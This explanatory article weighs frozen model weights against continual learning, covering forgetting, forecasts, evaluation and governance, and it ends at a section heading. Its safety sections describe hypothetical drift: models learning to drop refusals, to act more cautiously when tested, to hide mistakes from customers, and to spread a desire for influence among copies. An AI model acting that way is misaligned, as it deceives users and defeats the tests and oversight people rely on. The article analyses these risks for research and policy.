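# Frozen weights or continual learning: the capability and competitive cost of keeping deployed AI models fixed

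## What frozen weights are, and what else in an AI system can change

An AI model has frozen weights when the numbers that determine its behaviour stay the same while people use it. Most large language models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, work this way. A company trains the model, tests it, releases it and leaves it unchanged until a newer version replaces it, so nothing users type alters that model's weights. The alternative is continual learning, in which a model makes lasting improvements from experience during deployment, roughly as a new employee does in the first months of a job.

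Researchers disagree about whether freezing a deployed model's weights is a handicap or a safeguard. Some think AI systems will fall short at much human work until they can learn on the job, while others think testing and oversight depend on the model staying the same. Both arguments are easier to follow if you know what a weight is and how much of an AI system can change while its weights stay fixed.

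### Training, release and use

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength, and a large model has billions of weights. To produce text, a computer turns the input into numbers, runs them through the layers, multiplying by the weights, and ends with a score for every possible next word fragment. To set the weights, a training program takes a piece of text, measures how badly the network predicted what came next, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves it slightly that way. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

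Pre-training, the first and largest round of training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the science. Developers then refine the model in a smaller round, post-training, using chosen examples and rewards for good outputs. Finally, they build the model into a system. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that combines GPT-5 and other models with a chat window, content filters and web access.

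At release, the developer either publishes the weights for anyone to download (an open-weight release) or keeps them and answers requests through an API, which lets other companies' software call the model. In both cases, running the finished model, called inference, reads the weights without changing them. The weights therefore stay frozen by default, and a developer who wants to change them has to run training again.

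A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment. It becomes a versioned release when a developer tests it, publishes it under a name and leaves it unchanged until something replaces it. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* commits the company to keeping the weights behind an existing model name unchanged and giving any updated version a new name. A customer who stays with a specific release after newer ones appear is using a pinned version.

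Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, name three drawbacks of retraining a model in service: the computing infrastructure it requires, the risk that the model loses old abilities, and the need to repeat evaluation and safety checks after every update. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, consider the repeated checking the greatest burden. A model in use accumulates a benchmark report, a review by testers who tried to provoke harmful behaviour, customers' own integration tests and perhaps an outside sign-off. All of these describe one exact set of weights, so they no longer describe the model in use once its weights change. Both groups have some reason to make these drawbacks look large, because they are presenting ways around them, and Tablan and colleagues also work for a company that makes a memory product.

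Like language models, agents trained by reinforcement learning typically stop learning once deployed, according to *Position* (2026), a paper that favours continual learning. This happens even where feedback keeps arriving, as in recommendation systems and on ride-sharing platforms.

### The parts that can change

*Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) represents a model as P_θ(d | c), the probability of an output d given an input c, with weights θ. Freezing the weights holds θ constant, but c can still change, as can the software that prepares c and acts on d.

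Suppose a software team uses a coding assistant on a project where the usual command for running tests wipes the team's shared database, so everyone has to use a different command. On Monday the assistant runs the usual command. A developer repairs the database and explains the rule to the assistant. That correction could be stored in any of six places.

It is already in the input context, which is everything the model receives with a request: standing instructions, the conversation so far, and the contents of opened files. The assistant will probably use the right command for the rest of the session. This is in-context learning, in which the model adapts to material in the current input without any change to its weights, and it ends with the session. Every session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, begins with a fresh context, according to the company's documentation.

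So the team writes the rule down in external memory, which is any store of notes or records that a model can read in later sessions. Claude Code has two kinds, a CLAUDE.md file where users write instructions and a set of notes that the model writes after corrections. The program loads both at the start of every conversation, but the model treats them as context, not binding rules, and can still get the command wrong.

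Notes of this sort can improve a model's performance while its weights stay fixed. Tablan and colleagues gave an external memory to an agent (a model that acts through software over many steps) and ran it four times through the same 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank. When the agent received only a right-or-wrong verdict after each attempt, its success rate was 1.6 times that of the same agent without memory, which could already search the bank's policy documents. When it also received the correct steps after each failure, its success rate was 2.6 times that of the agent without memory. Because the agent was repeating tasks, the experiment is better evidence that notes help with later attempts at the same task than that they help with unfamiliar work.

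Tools are things a model can operate, such as a file search, a command line or a web browser. The team could prevent the mistake by supplying a test tool that runs only the safe command, even though the model would have learned nothing.

A program surrounding all of this, which engineers call a scaffold or harness, decides which files and notes enter the context and which tools are available. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes Claude Code itself as the harness around the model. The team could add a check to the harness that blocks the dangerous command whatever the model outputs.

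The vendor can change the harness too, for every user at once. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes outside the weights. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning. A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. A new instruction to keep answers short contributed to worse coding, with a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. None of the three changes affected customers who called the same models through the API, but Anthropic warns them that changes to its request routing, safety classifiers or sampling logic can slightly alter behaviour even when the weights stay the same.

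An adapter, a small set of extra trained weights added to an unchanged base model, comes closer to changing the model. If the model's owner allows it, the team could train one on its own code and its log of corrections. While the adapter is attached, every answer depends partly on weights that did not exist when the model was released. Removing it restores the original model exactly.

Finally, the model's developer could change the weights themselves by training the model on Monday's session. If one model serves everybody, the change would affect every customer, including teams for whom the usual command is correct, and the model in service would no longer be the one that passed the pre-release tests.

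People use "continual learning" for several of these. Tablan and colleagues apply it to memory alone, so "weight-based continual learning" is clearer when the weights change. Users want an assistant to remember a preference tomorrow, follow a changed policy next week and keep the abilities that passed testing last month. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) argue that lumping these demands together leads to bad engineering, because a weight update is a poor way to meet them all at once. They would put new information in memory first, where someone can correct or delete it, and retrain only on what proves stable. Their argument is conceptual and has no experiment behind it, but it fits the test-command example well because that rule concerns one project and may change next month.

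Changes outside the weights also carry risks. Qiu points out that poisoned notes, or many small changes to stored material, can shift what a system refuses to do after its checkpoint has passed a safety evaluation. He wants operators to be able to undo memory changes and weight changes separately, with a record of each that an auditor can inspect.

### Why new training damages old abilities

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network is trained on something new. The problem is older than language models. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), a paper on reversing this loss, cites McCloskey and Cohen's 1989 study of "catastrophic interference".

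The mechanism follows from how training works. Let A(θ) be the model's error on old material and B(θ) its error on new material. One training step on the new material moves the weights to

θ′ = θ − η∇B(θ)

where ∇B(θ) is the list of slopes showing how the new error responds to each weight, and η is a small step size. The old error appears nowhere in that formula, so nothing in the step protects it. To a first approximation it changes by

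A(θ′) − A(θ) ≈ −η ∇A(θ) · ∇B(θ).

The dot stands for multiplying each weight's slope for the old material by its slope for the new, then adding up the results. Changing a weight to improve the new ability also improves the old one if the two slopes have the same sign, and worsens it if they have opposite signs. If the total is negative, the old error rises.

*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) found that between 50% and 75% of the weights worked against the retained knowledge, while the remaining 25% to 50% supported it, generally too weakly to compensate. Ordinary pre-training largely avoids this loss of knowledge because it mixes its material, so a step that damages the model's French is soon followed by one that repairs it. A week of training on one company's code doesn't include those repairing steps.

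The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) probably oversimplifies forgetting when it says that new updates physically overwrite old knowledge and that only retraining can bring it back. Experiments in *A Deafening Silence* (2026), on models of up to 1.4 billion weights, traced the forgetting mainly to the output embeddings of word fragments that rarely occurred in the new text. These embeddings are the weights that score each fragment as a possible next output. Changing one training setting for that part of the network removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven stable configurations, with the largest tests using 12 billion weights. Editing the same weights after training reversed less than 5% of the forgetting. These models are small by current standards, and the method works where the new text leaves out much of the vocabulary, so it does not solve forgetting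 in general.

A more familiar remedy is replay, which mixes old material in with the new. Liu and colleagues taught a model a series of tasks and found that after five later updates it retained 19.3% of the first task without replay and 84.8% with it. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (2025) objects that many open models come without their original training data and that repeating that data makes training more expensive. A company that trained its own model normally has the data, so the remaining objection for large developers is cost.

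### How often the weights change

Online learning means updating a model's weights in small steps as new data arrive from use. It is at the opposite extreme from frozen weights, and most commercial models are far from working this way.

- **Never.** A model on a device or a closed network can run on its original weights until someone retires it.
- **Yearly.** A manufacturer might replace the model along with an annual software release.
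- **Every few months.** Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 on 16 April.
- **Every few hours.** Cursor, which sells a coding assistant, has retrained a model on its users' behaviour at intervals as short as five hours.
- **After each interaction.** Every exchange alters the weights before the next one begins.

A model updated every five hours is still frozen between updates. It answers requests from a fixed checkpoint while training runs on a separate copy, and the servers then load the result. "Frozen" and "learning" are therefore not two separate kinds of system. The interval matters because it limits how much testing a company can do before people rely on the new weights. A company that updates every five hours releases about 1,750 versions a year.

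The definition also has to refer to the weights that do the computing rather than the file they came from. Developers often save space by rounding each weight to one of sixteen values. Liu and colleagues found a way to train changes so small that rounding the updated weights reproduces the published file exactly. The updated weights are not frozen, since the model can now answer questions that it previously got wrong. Liu and colleagues accept that the original test results do not carry over to the updated model.

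### Two rules that people confuse

People arguing about freezing often treat two rules as one. The release rule keeps deployed weights fixed until a new version has been tested, and the data rule bars developers from ever training on what users say and do.

A company can follow one of these rules while breaking the other. If it collects six months of coding sessions with permission, trains its next model on them, tests that model and publishes it under a new name, it follows the release rule but breaks the data rule. If it updates a live model every night on licensed newspaper articles without testing the result, it follows the data rule but breaks the release rule.

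The difference between the release rule and the data rule matters commercially. Qiu describes records of coding sessions becoming training material for both the next model and the next harness. This is a form of data flywheel, a loop in which users supply data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more users. The release rule allows this loop but adds a delay and a test to each round, while the data rule stops it by cutting off the user data.

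"Frozen-weight norm" here means a shared release rule, voluntary or legal, that deployed weights do not change between tested releases. The rule permits learning from users and does not restrict changes to memory, tools or the harness. How strict it is depends on what counts as testing. A five-hour retraining cycle complies if a ten-minute automated check is enough, but has to stop if the rule demands weeks of outside review.

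Checking the two rules would also take different evidence. For the release rule, an inspector needs to know that the weights in service match the ones that passed the tests. Attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which software and data it has loaded, could in principle provide that. For the data rule, the inspector would have to trace where all the training material came from.

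## The argument that AI lacks an essential ability without continual learning

The best-known case against leaving deployed models unchanged comes from Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast. He spent more than a hundred hours building language-model tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help draft essays, and he rated the results five out of ten. In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he explained why he couldn't improve them much.

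Patel thinks an employee's usefulness depends more on learning on the job than on raw intelligence. Over six months, a new video editor learns what the audience likes and what the host cares about, examines her own failures, and picks up small efficiencies. A language model can do something similar within a session. When Patel rewrote a bad paragraph and told the model why, its next suggestions improved, but the improvement vanished when the session ended. So a model might manage many of a job's subtasks and still be unable to do the whole job.

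He therefore blames the models, not timid managers, for large companies' failure to transform their work with AI. He guessed that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared, though nobody can check this now because progress continued.

Patel argues that users' written instructions can't replace continual learning. He compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending her away at the first mistake, and handing written notes to the next student, who has also never played. However good the notes become, he says, no student will play well on a first try. He also describes Claude Code undoing an optimisation he had worked out with it, because the summary of their session left out the reason for it.

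The analogy works well for physical skills such as breath control, which nobody can write down, but less well for office work, where an editor can write down that viewers skip long introductions. A model also starts every session in the same state, so a team can keep revising its notes until they work for that model. The bank experiment described earlier is also evidence against the claim that notes teach almost nothing, at least for repeated tasks.

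Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented under Patel's essay that ordinary fine-tuning with some reinforcement learning would probably handle the podcasting tasks, but that nobody had yet made this easy for customers. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that models can do the same but are worse at judging their own work and need more examples. If he is right, unfreezing the weights wouldn't be enough to produce a good employee, because the model would still learn slowly from corrections.

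### Sutskever and Sutton

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, offers a diagnosis closer to Greenblatt's than to Patel's. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this a very fundamental problem. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in Transformer, reports that he also agrees with Patel about continual learning. But poor generalisation affects all of a model's learning, including before release, so a developer could fix it and still freeze the model's weights.

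Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects to freezing a model's weights at all. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises his "big world hypothesis" as the claim that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. On this view, an agent's knowledge is always approximate and the agent has to keep correcting it as it meets more of the world, so no amount of training before release would be enough. Sutton puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence and considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

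The hypothesis is plausible, but it includes no estimate of how quickly an approximation goes out of date. A robot in an unfamiliar building may need to adjust within seconds, while a model that drafts contracts may not need to until the law changes.

### Whether fixed weights rule out some kinds of learning

Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, makes the stronger claim that some kinds of learning are impossible for a model with fixed weights, however long its input and however good its notes. His example of real learning is AlphaZero, a game-playing system that began with random weights and reached expert level by playing against itself. It had no expert games to copy, and each thing it learned became the basis for the next. He thinks longer inputs and better notes address the loss of information, but not the harder problem of building new understanding.

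Byrnes imagines training a language model on text with all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, removed, and then putting several linear algebra textbooks into its context. He predicts that the model couldn't solve hard problems that the books don't cover or develop the subject further.

Byrnes's reason is that a model can take only a limited number of steps in sequence. A model with L layers performs about L steps, each depending on the last, every time it produces a word fragment. To understand eigenvectors, you first need to understand matrix multiplication, and before that, matrices. A student works through this over weeks, and her brain changes as she learns, so each chapter makes sense by the time she reaches it. The model's weights don't change to encode what a matrix is, so it has to work through the whole chain again, within L layers, for every fragment it writes. Byrnes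 says that notes to itself don't help, because they are just more text about matrices.

The last step of Byrnes's argument is the weak one. Each fragment the model writes goes back in at the bottom layer, so a model with L layers that writes T fragments can take up to about L × T dependent steps. The model can also write down a conclusion that took many steps to reach and then start from it. But if the vocabulary has 100,000 fragments, each one carries at most about 17 bits back to the bottom layer, whereas training can adjust billions of weights. Byrnes accepts that a model could in principle perform any computation by writing to itself, but denies that this would work in practice for deep subjects. His argument therefore gives a reason to expect difficulty but does not prove that it is impossible for a model to learn this way. Whether a model could learn to write explanations that its own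 lower layers absorb quickly is an empirical question, and nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when he proposed it.

Even if he is right, and the weights must therefore change before a model can understand a new field, they need not change between tested releases. A developer who retrains every few months could train the next version on the new textbooks. Freezing would then delay each round of ideas by a few months. That delay is serious for a group of AI scientists trying to invent one field after another, but minor for a model that answers an insurer's phones.

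### Replies: scale, written memory and occasional updates

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, answered Patel in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He argues that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for AI's current path, and calls it "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle researchers can't resist. He expects larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a special method. He thinks someone will eventually solve the problem Patel describes, but that the result will be a new type of AI rather than a better version of today's. Transformer also quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks language models would transform the economy even if they stayed near their current level and never learned continually.

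A more detailed case for doing without weight updates relies on written memory. At the end of each task, the model writes a few short notes that it will always see and longer documentation that it can search when needed. Current models do this badly, perhaps because it is hard for a model to distinguish what it learned during the task from what a fresh copy of itself would already know.

A developer could train that skill directly. One copy of the model does a task and writes notes, and fresh copies then read them and attempt further tasks. The reward for the notes would be

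R = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) − λm

where s₁ to sₙ are the later copies' scores, m is the length of the notes, and λ sets the penalty for length. Some of the later tasks should be unrelated to the first, so that the model also learns when to ignore what it wrote.

The space for a model's notes need not run out quickly. For example, a model might be able to read a million fragments of text at once and need half of that space for its task. If it added 10,000 fragments of notes a day, the notes would fill the other half in 50 days, or in 500 days if it wrote a tenth as much. By then its developer may have released a successor that inherits and condenses the notes. These figures are invented, and the training scheme is an untested proposal. Neither addresses Byrnes's doubt that notes can teach a model to understand what it couldn't understand before.

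For many jobs, the lack of continual learning may not matter. In *Why We Need Continual Learning*, Aubakirova and Bornstein (2026) concede that context is enough when the answer already exists and the model only has to find it. They think context fails for discovery, for contests against an adapting opponent, and for knowledge that people can't put into words. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in the field, so their concession is more informative than the rest of their argument because it goes against their employer's interest.

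Existing memory systems fall short even on the easier kind of job. Parth Asawa told Snorkel AI, in a discussion of a benchmark called Continual Learning Bench, that coding agents explore the same codebase again in every session, while a person stops exploring it after one or two tasks. Plain in-context learning also beat more elaborate memory systems on his benchmark, so better note-keeping software may not supply the missing ability.

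*Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) takes a position between Patel's and Lambert's. The paper describes two problems with a core model that never changes. First, the model's memory either grows without limit, which makes the model slow and less accurate, or compresses old material and loses something important. Second, no memory lets the model adapt to a fundamental change in its environment or in what users want. It also argues that constant weight updates cause forgetting and unstable training.

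Their design uses both kinds of learning at different speeds. While the agent is working, its weights stay fixed, and it stores experiences in a long-term memory and retrieves them into its context. Occasionally, when it has gathered enough experiences and nobody is using it, it replays them to train the general lessons into the core model, and can then discard some of the stored material. Like Abbas and colleagues, they argue from principle and haven't tested the whole design. If they are right, much of the conflict over freezing goes away, because weight updates would be rare enough for a developer to test each one before anyone relies on it.

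### The 2025 forecasts and what companies have built

Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave even odds that this would happen by the end of 2028, because he expects AI systems to speed up AI research before then. People at AI companies sounded more confident. In August 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer.

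Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, noted that AI companies were paying for practice environments to teach models skills such as using Excel or a web browser before release. A company that expected to have a human-like learner soon would have little reason to do that, since the learner could pick up Excel at work. This spending is fair evidence of what companies expected but weak evidence of what was possible, because a careful company would pay for both practice environments and work on continual learning. In an essay that month on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he forecast that laboratories would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, that it would count as progress, and that human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

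So far Patel's forecast looks better than Douglas's. In August 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel still placed a solution in the future and complained that models had to write themselves notes from session to session. In July 2026, Founder Park's *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了*, an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reported that no team had got the full loop working, in which a deployed model acts, gathers experience, finds a useful signal and writes it back into its weights. Douglas's forecast runs until December, but he did not say what would count as "satisfying". Amodei's remark can't be scored because he gave no date.

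The large laboratories' work on continual learning mostly leaves the main model's weights fixed. Anthropic's Claude Code stores lessons as text. Google's Titans design, Transformer explains, attaches a small memory network that changes its own weights when something surprising happens, while the core model stays frozen. Google's later Nested Learning goes further by giving a model some layers that update quickly and others that update slowly. But its demonstration model had at most 1.3 billion weights, and Google didn't test whether it could learn new skills in real settings. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, doubted that the method was enough. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said it was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less".

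Start-ups have raised money to adapt models to individual customers. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 and raised about $2 billion within five months, at a valuation of $12 billion, according to Founder Park. Its first model, Inkling, appeared in July 2026 as a base for customers to fine-tune. Trajectory, which has 18 employees and retrains open models on feedback from customers' own applications, raised $45 million at a valuation of $300 million, Inc. Russia reports. Engram's founders want to train a team's knowledge into the weights, to give the model a long-serving employee's knowledge of the company, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. Sequoia led Trajectory's funding round, so its interviews with people in the field are partly promotion.

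Current products are more modest than the claims made for them. Mind Lab, a Chinese laboratory, says its Macaron V1 supports continual learning natively. Founder Park describes it as a frozen model of 744 billion weights with four trainable adapters of one billion each, about half a percent of the total. Developers can add another adapter for a new skill. This fits Patel's forecast of a product that is called continual learning and makes some progress, and it shows how much forecast dates depend on the definition. Andrew Lampinen's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) defines continual learning as the ability to keep improving throughout a system's existence. A model that gets a new adapter each month might meet that definition, but it would fall far short of what Byrnes means.

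### How much models improved with fixed weights

Models with fixed weights have become much more capable. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%, which would still leave Claude Opus 4.5 above four hours. By May, METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, though METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

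The pace surprised forecasters too. The AI forecasting blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) published a prediction for the year's time horizon in mid-January, and by early March its author considered the prediction clearly too conservative.

These gains support Greenblatt's position. In June 2025 he wrote that AI systems couldn't match a person given three hours on a software task, and that the usual cause was poor judgement or general confusion, not an inability to learn on the job. Developers got past three hours, at least at METR's 50% success rate, by training better models and freezing them, though continual learning might have added to that progress.

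METR's results are much less informative about Patel's video editor. In METR's tests, a model attempts a task and stops. Forgetting the task afterwards does no harm, because no later task depends on it. An employer therefore can't tell from a 16-hour time horizon whether the model will be better at the job in its sixth month than in its first.

Some forgetting matters less when tasks are longer. If a coding agent spends ten minutes relearning its way around a codebase, that is a sixth of a one-hour task but only about 1% of a 16-hour one. Longer tasks don't help when the agent repeats a mistake that the editor corrected last week, and they give it more chances to do so. To measure the effect of these repeated mistakes, someone would have to give a model and a new employee the same job for six months, with the same corrections, and compare how much each improved.

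## The argument for keeping deployed weights fixed

The main argument for keeping weights fixed is that test results apply only to the weights that were tested. After six months of learning on the job, an employer would have a model that nobody had tested. Some researchers add that a learning model would tend to change for the worse, either because it picks up bad habits from its work or because competition favours the copies that have them.

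### What a safety test describes

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) makes the testing argument with CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant. Testers find that CodeBot refuses requests for malware, gives only limited help with known software vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default, so it passes and goes into use. Those findings hold until the next version if its weights are frozen, but if the weights update whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion, customers in month six are using a model that the testers never tested.

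The findings could become wrong without anyone attacking the model. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for good reasons, and it gets better at exploiting such flaws. Users object to its refusals, usually because they have legitimate work to do, and it learns to give way. It might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and behave more cautiously with testers than with customers.

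The gradual weakening of refusals seems the most likely of these, because user satisfaction doesn't measure harm. A criminal is as pleased to get working malware as a security tester is, and the people the malware harms don't rate the answer.

Repeating the tests after every update would be expensive. In a keynote talk to researchers, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan (2025) argued that current test methods and post-training with reinforcement learning both cost too much to run continually. She asked her audience to imagine that every Fortune 500 company had its own model, updated every minute, which would produce about 263 million versions a year.

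Frozen weights also let evidence accumulate. Suppose a tester wants 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than one request in 10,000. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent requests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails on 1 in 10,000 requests, the chance that a tester sees no failures drops below 5% after about 30,000 representative requests. A tester therefore needs roughly that many in a row without a failure to rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence. Several testers can collect them over months if the model stays the same. If a new version came out every five hours and testing started over each time, it would take more than 50 million requests a year.

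Test results probably lose their value gradually as a model learns, because a version that differs slightly from the last one will usually behave much like it. The Oxford Martin article describes an evaluation of a learning model as having a half-life, but doesn't estimate its length. A tester can't infer the half-life from the size of the weight change either, since Liu and colleagues' updates were small enough to vanish when rounded but still changed the model's answers.

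Another drawback of frequent testing is that a model that learns from everything also learns from its tests. Chan warns that it could overfit to them. A developer could avoid much of this by testing a copy with its learning switched off, but the tests would still influence the model if the developer used the scores to decide which updates to keep.

Chan thinks some methods might still work after the change, but she doubts that they are enough. One is a separate classifier that checks outputs while the model is in use. Another is metamorphic testing, which checks whether two answers are related in the right way, even if the correct answer has changed. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic law in the same way by day and by night, whatever the law currently is.

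Letting deployed weights change would also complicate legal responsibility. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, imagines a developer that successfully trains its model not to discriminate by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use then teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but didn't intend it and probably couldn't have detected it. The developer could have detected it but no longer controlled the model. Saved checkpoints would help an investigator find out when the discrimination began, but wouldn't settle who should be liable for it.

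### What can change while the weights stay fixed

One objection to a weight freeze is that it fixes only part of what testers care about. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, call a system frozen only if nothing it carries over from the past can change its behaviour, whether in its weights, its notes or earlier turns of the conversation. By that standard, a chatbot that remembers its users isn't frozen, even if its weights are. They also point out that a model's safeguards can already weaken within one long conversation, and that some users exploit this to get past its refusals.

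An AI system can also gain capabilities while its model's weights stay fixed. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) sort these gains by source in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. One source is extra computing at the time of use. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times more tokens (word fragments). Another is better tools, such as the code browser and debugger that Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gives a language model. Big Sleep was the first language-model agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw. A government could also add capabilities by combining a model with classified data on pathogens, which the developer's testers would never have seen.

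Most of this costs little compared with training a large model, and once somebody works out a good harness, the design spreads freely. So CodeBot could keep its original weights and still fail its malware test in month six because someone had given it a debugger and good notes.

This objection is strongest if written memory can replace weight updates, a possibility that Samuel Knoche, in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, also takes seriously. Developers would then lose very little by freezing the weights. But notes that can teach a model a whole job can also change its behaviour a great deal, so freezing the weights would also provide less protection.

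Still, testers are better off when only the notes change, because they can delete the notes and recover the model they tested. A harmful lesson in the weights is much harder to remove because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, nobody knows how to cut out a single lesson reliably. The developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint, but loses everything useful the model has learned since.

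### How a learning model might drift

The testing argument would apply even if learning made models behave better on average. The drift argument is that learning would often make them behave worse by default.

Before release, a developer chooses what a model learns from, and can remove exercises that reward cheating and add examples of honest behaviour. A model that keeps learning after deployment learns from whatever its job rewards, much as lawyers whose firms reward billable hours may become less honest about their time, and salespeople may become better at manipulating customers. A malicious user could also teach the model something harmful in small pieces that each look innocent, whereas a developer who retrains every few months can examine the whole dataset first. And if the developer had kept material on biological weapons out of pre-training, the model might still learn it after deployment.

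Experience could also change a model's goals. An agent that works on a project for months has to consider which of its aims are worth pursuing, and it may decide that several are really one simpler aim. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, calls this value systematisation. People do it when they start from ordinary moral rules and conclude that only total happiness matters. That might lead them to care more about animals, but a version concerned only with suffering might lead them to justify killing everyone to end it. A model without memory loses such conclusions when the session ends, but a model that trains on its own reasoning could keep them.

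Finally, when copies share weight updates, one copy's mistakes spread to the others. Suppose one copy among thousands acquires a lasting desire for influence. It has a reason to pass that desire on, because later copies with the same desire will work towards the same end. A copy whose only goal is to finish its current task has no such reason, so the worst goals may be the most likely to spread. Freezing the weights stops goals from spreading through weight updates, but harmful goals could still arise after testing and spread through shared context, according to Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*.

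The claim about what jobs reward has the best support because fine-tuning experiments have found that even harmless training data can weaken refusals. The claim about goals is more speculative. A model can reason carefully about how to do a job without considering whether the job is worth doing, and researchers disagree about whether future models would question their main goals.

Learning after deployment might also improve a model's values. If a model misbehaves in a situation its developer never imagined, the developer could train it on that case the same day, and the correction might hold up better than an added instruction. A frozen model keeps the fault until the next release, and anyone who has found a way round its refusals can keep using that method. But somebody has to notice misbehaviour and supply the correction, while the rewards for doing the job arrive automatically, so a model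 could learn to do its job faster than it learns to behave well.

Chan thinks the two problems may have the same solution. Losing safety training is a case of catastrophic forgetting, so a method that reliably protected old knowledge could protect a model's values too. She suggests that a model's core beliefs might be made harder to change than its peripheral ones, perhaps by keeping them in modules that never change. That would mean freezing some of the weights, and developers would need to be able to find where in the model the values are stored.

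The delay in correcting a frozen model is a drawback, but in the meantime developers can block the behaviour in the harness, withdraw the model or return to the previous version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. How long the fault stays in the weights depends on how long the tests take. A rule could allow shorter tests for urgent safety fixes, although companies would then have a reason to call ordinary updates urgent.

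### Selection among copies

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will meet the three conditions for natural selection, which are variation, inheritance and differences in success. AI systems differ from one another, new ones resemble the old ones they are based on, and some spread more than others. He expects companies and armies under competitive pressure to keep and copy whichever systems serve them best. Over time, he thinks, this will favour agents that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power, even if nobody wants that outcome.

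An equation that George Price published in 1970 helps to show what a freeze would do. Let z be 1 for a copy that hides its mistakes and 0 for a copy that doesn't, and let w be the number of successors that each copy has. The average of z then changes in one round by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

where w̄ is the average of w. The first term measures whether copies with the habit have more successors. The second measures how successors differ from the copies they came from.

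Suppose that 10 of an assistant's 100 copies have learned on the job to hide their mistakes. Customers notice fewer errors from those ten, so each becomes the starting point for two new copies, while every other copy becomes the starting point for one. The share that hide mistakes rises from 10% to 18% in one round, and the whole increase comes from the first term, the covariance. If the weights never change, every copy has the same built-in tendency to hide mistakes. The covariance is then zero, and customers' choices among copies can't make the tendency more common.

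A freeze removes only this source of variation. Rival companies would still train different models, and each company would base its next model on whatever had sold well. Notes and harnesses differ from one customer to another, and people copy the ones that work. A freeze would therefore slow selection and add a test between rounds, but it wouldn't stop selection. Selection by people can also favour good traits. For example, a company that rejects every model it catches lying is selecting for honesty, but also for lies that its tests miss.

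The evolutionary argument is the weakest of the three as a case for freezing weights in particular. The remedies in Hendrycks's abstract are careful design of agents' motivations, constraints on their actions, and institutions that encourage cooperation.

### Who has asked for a freeze

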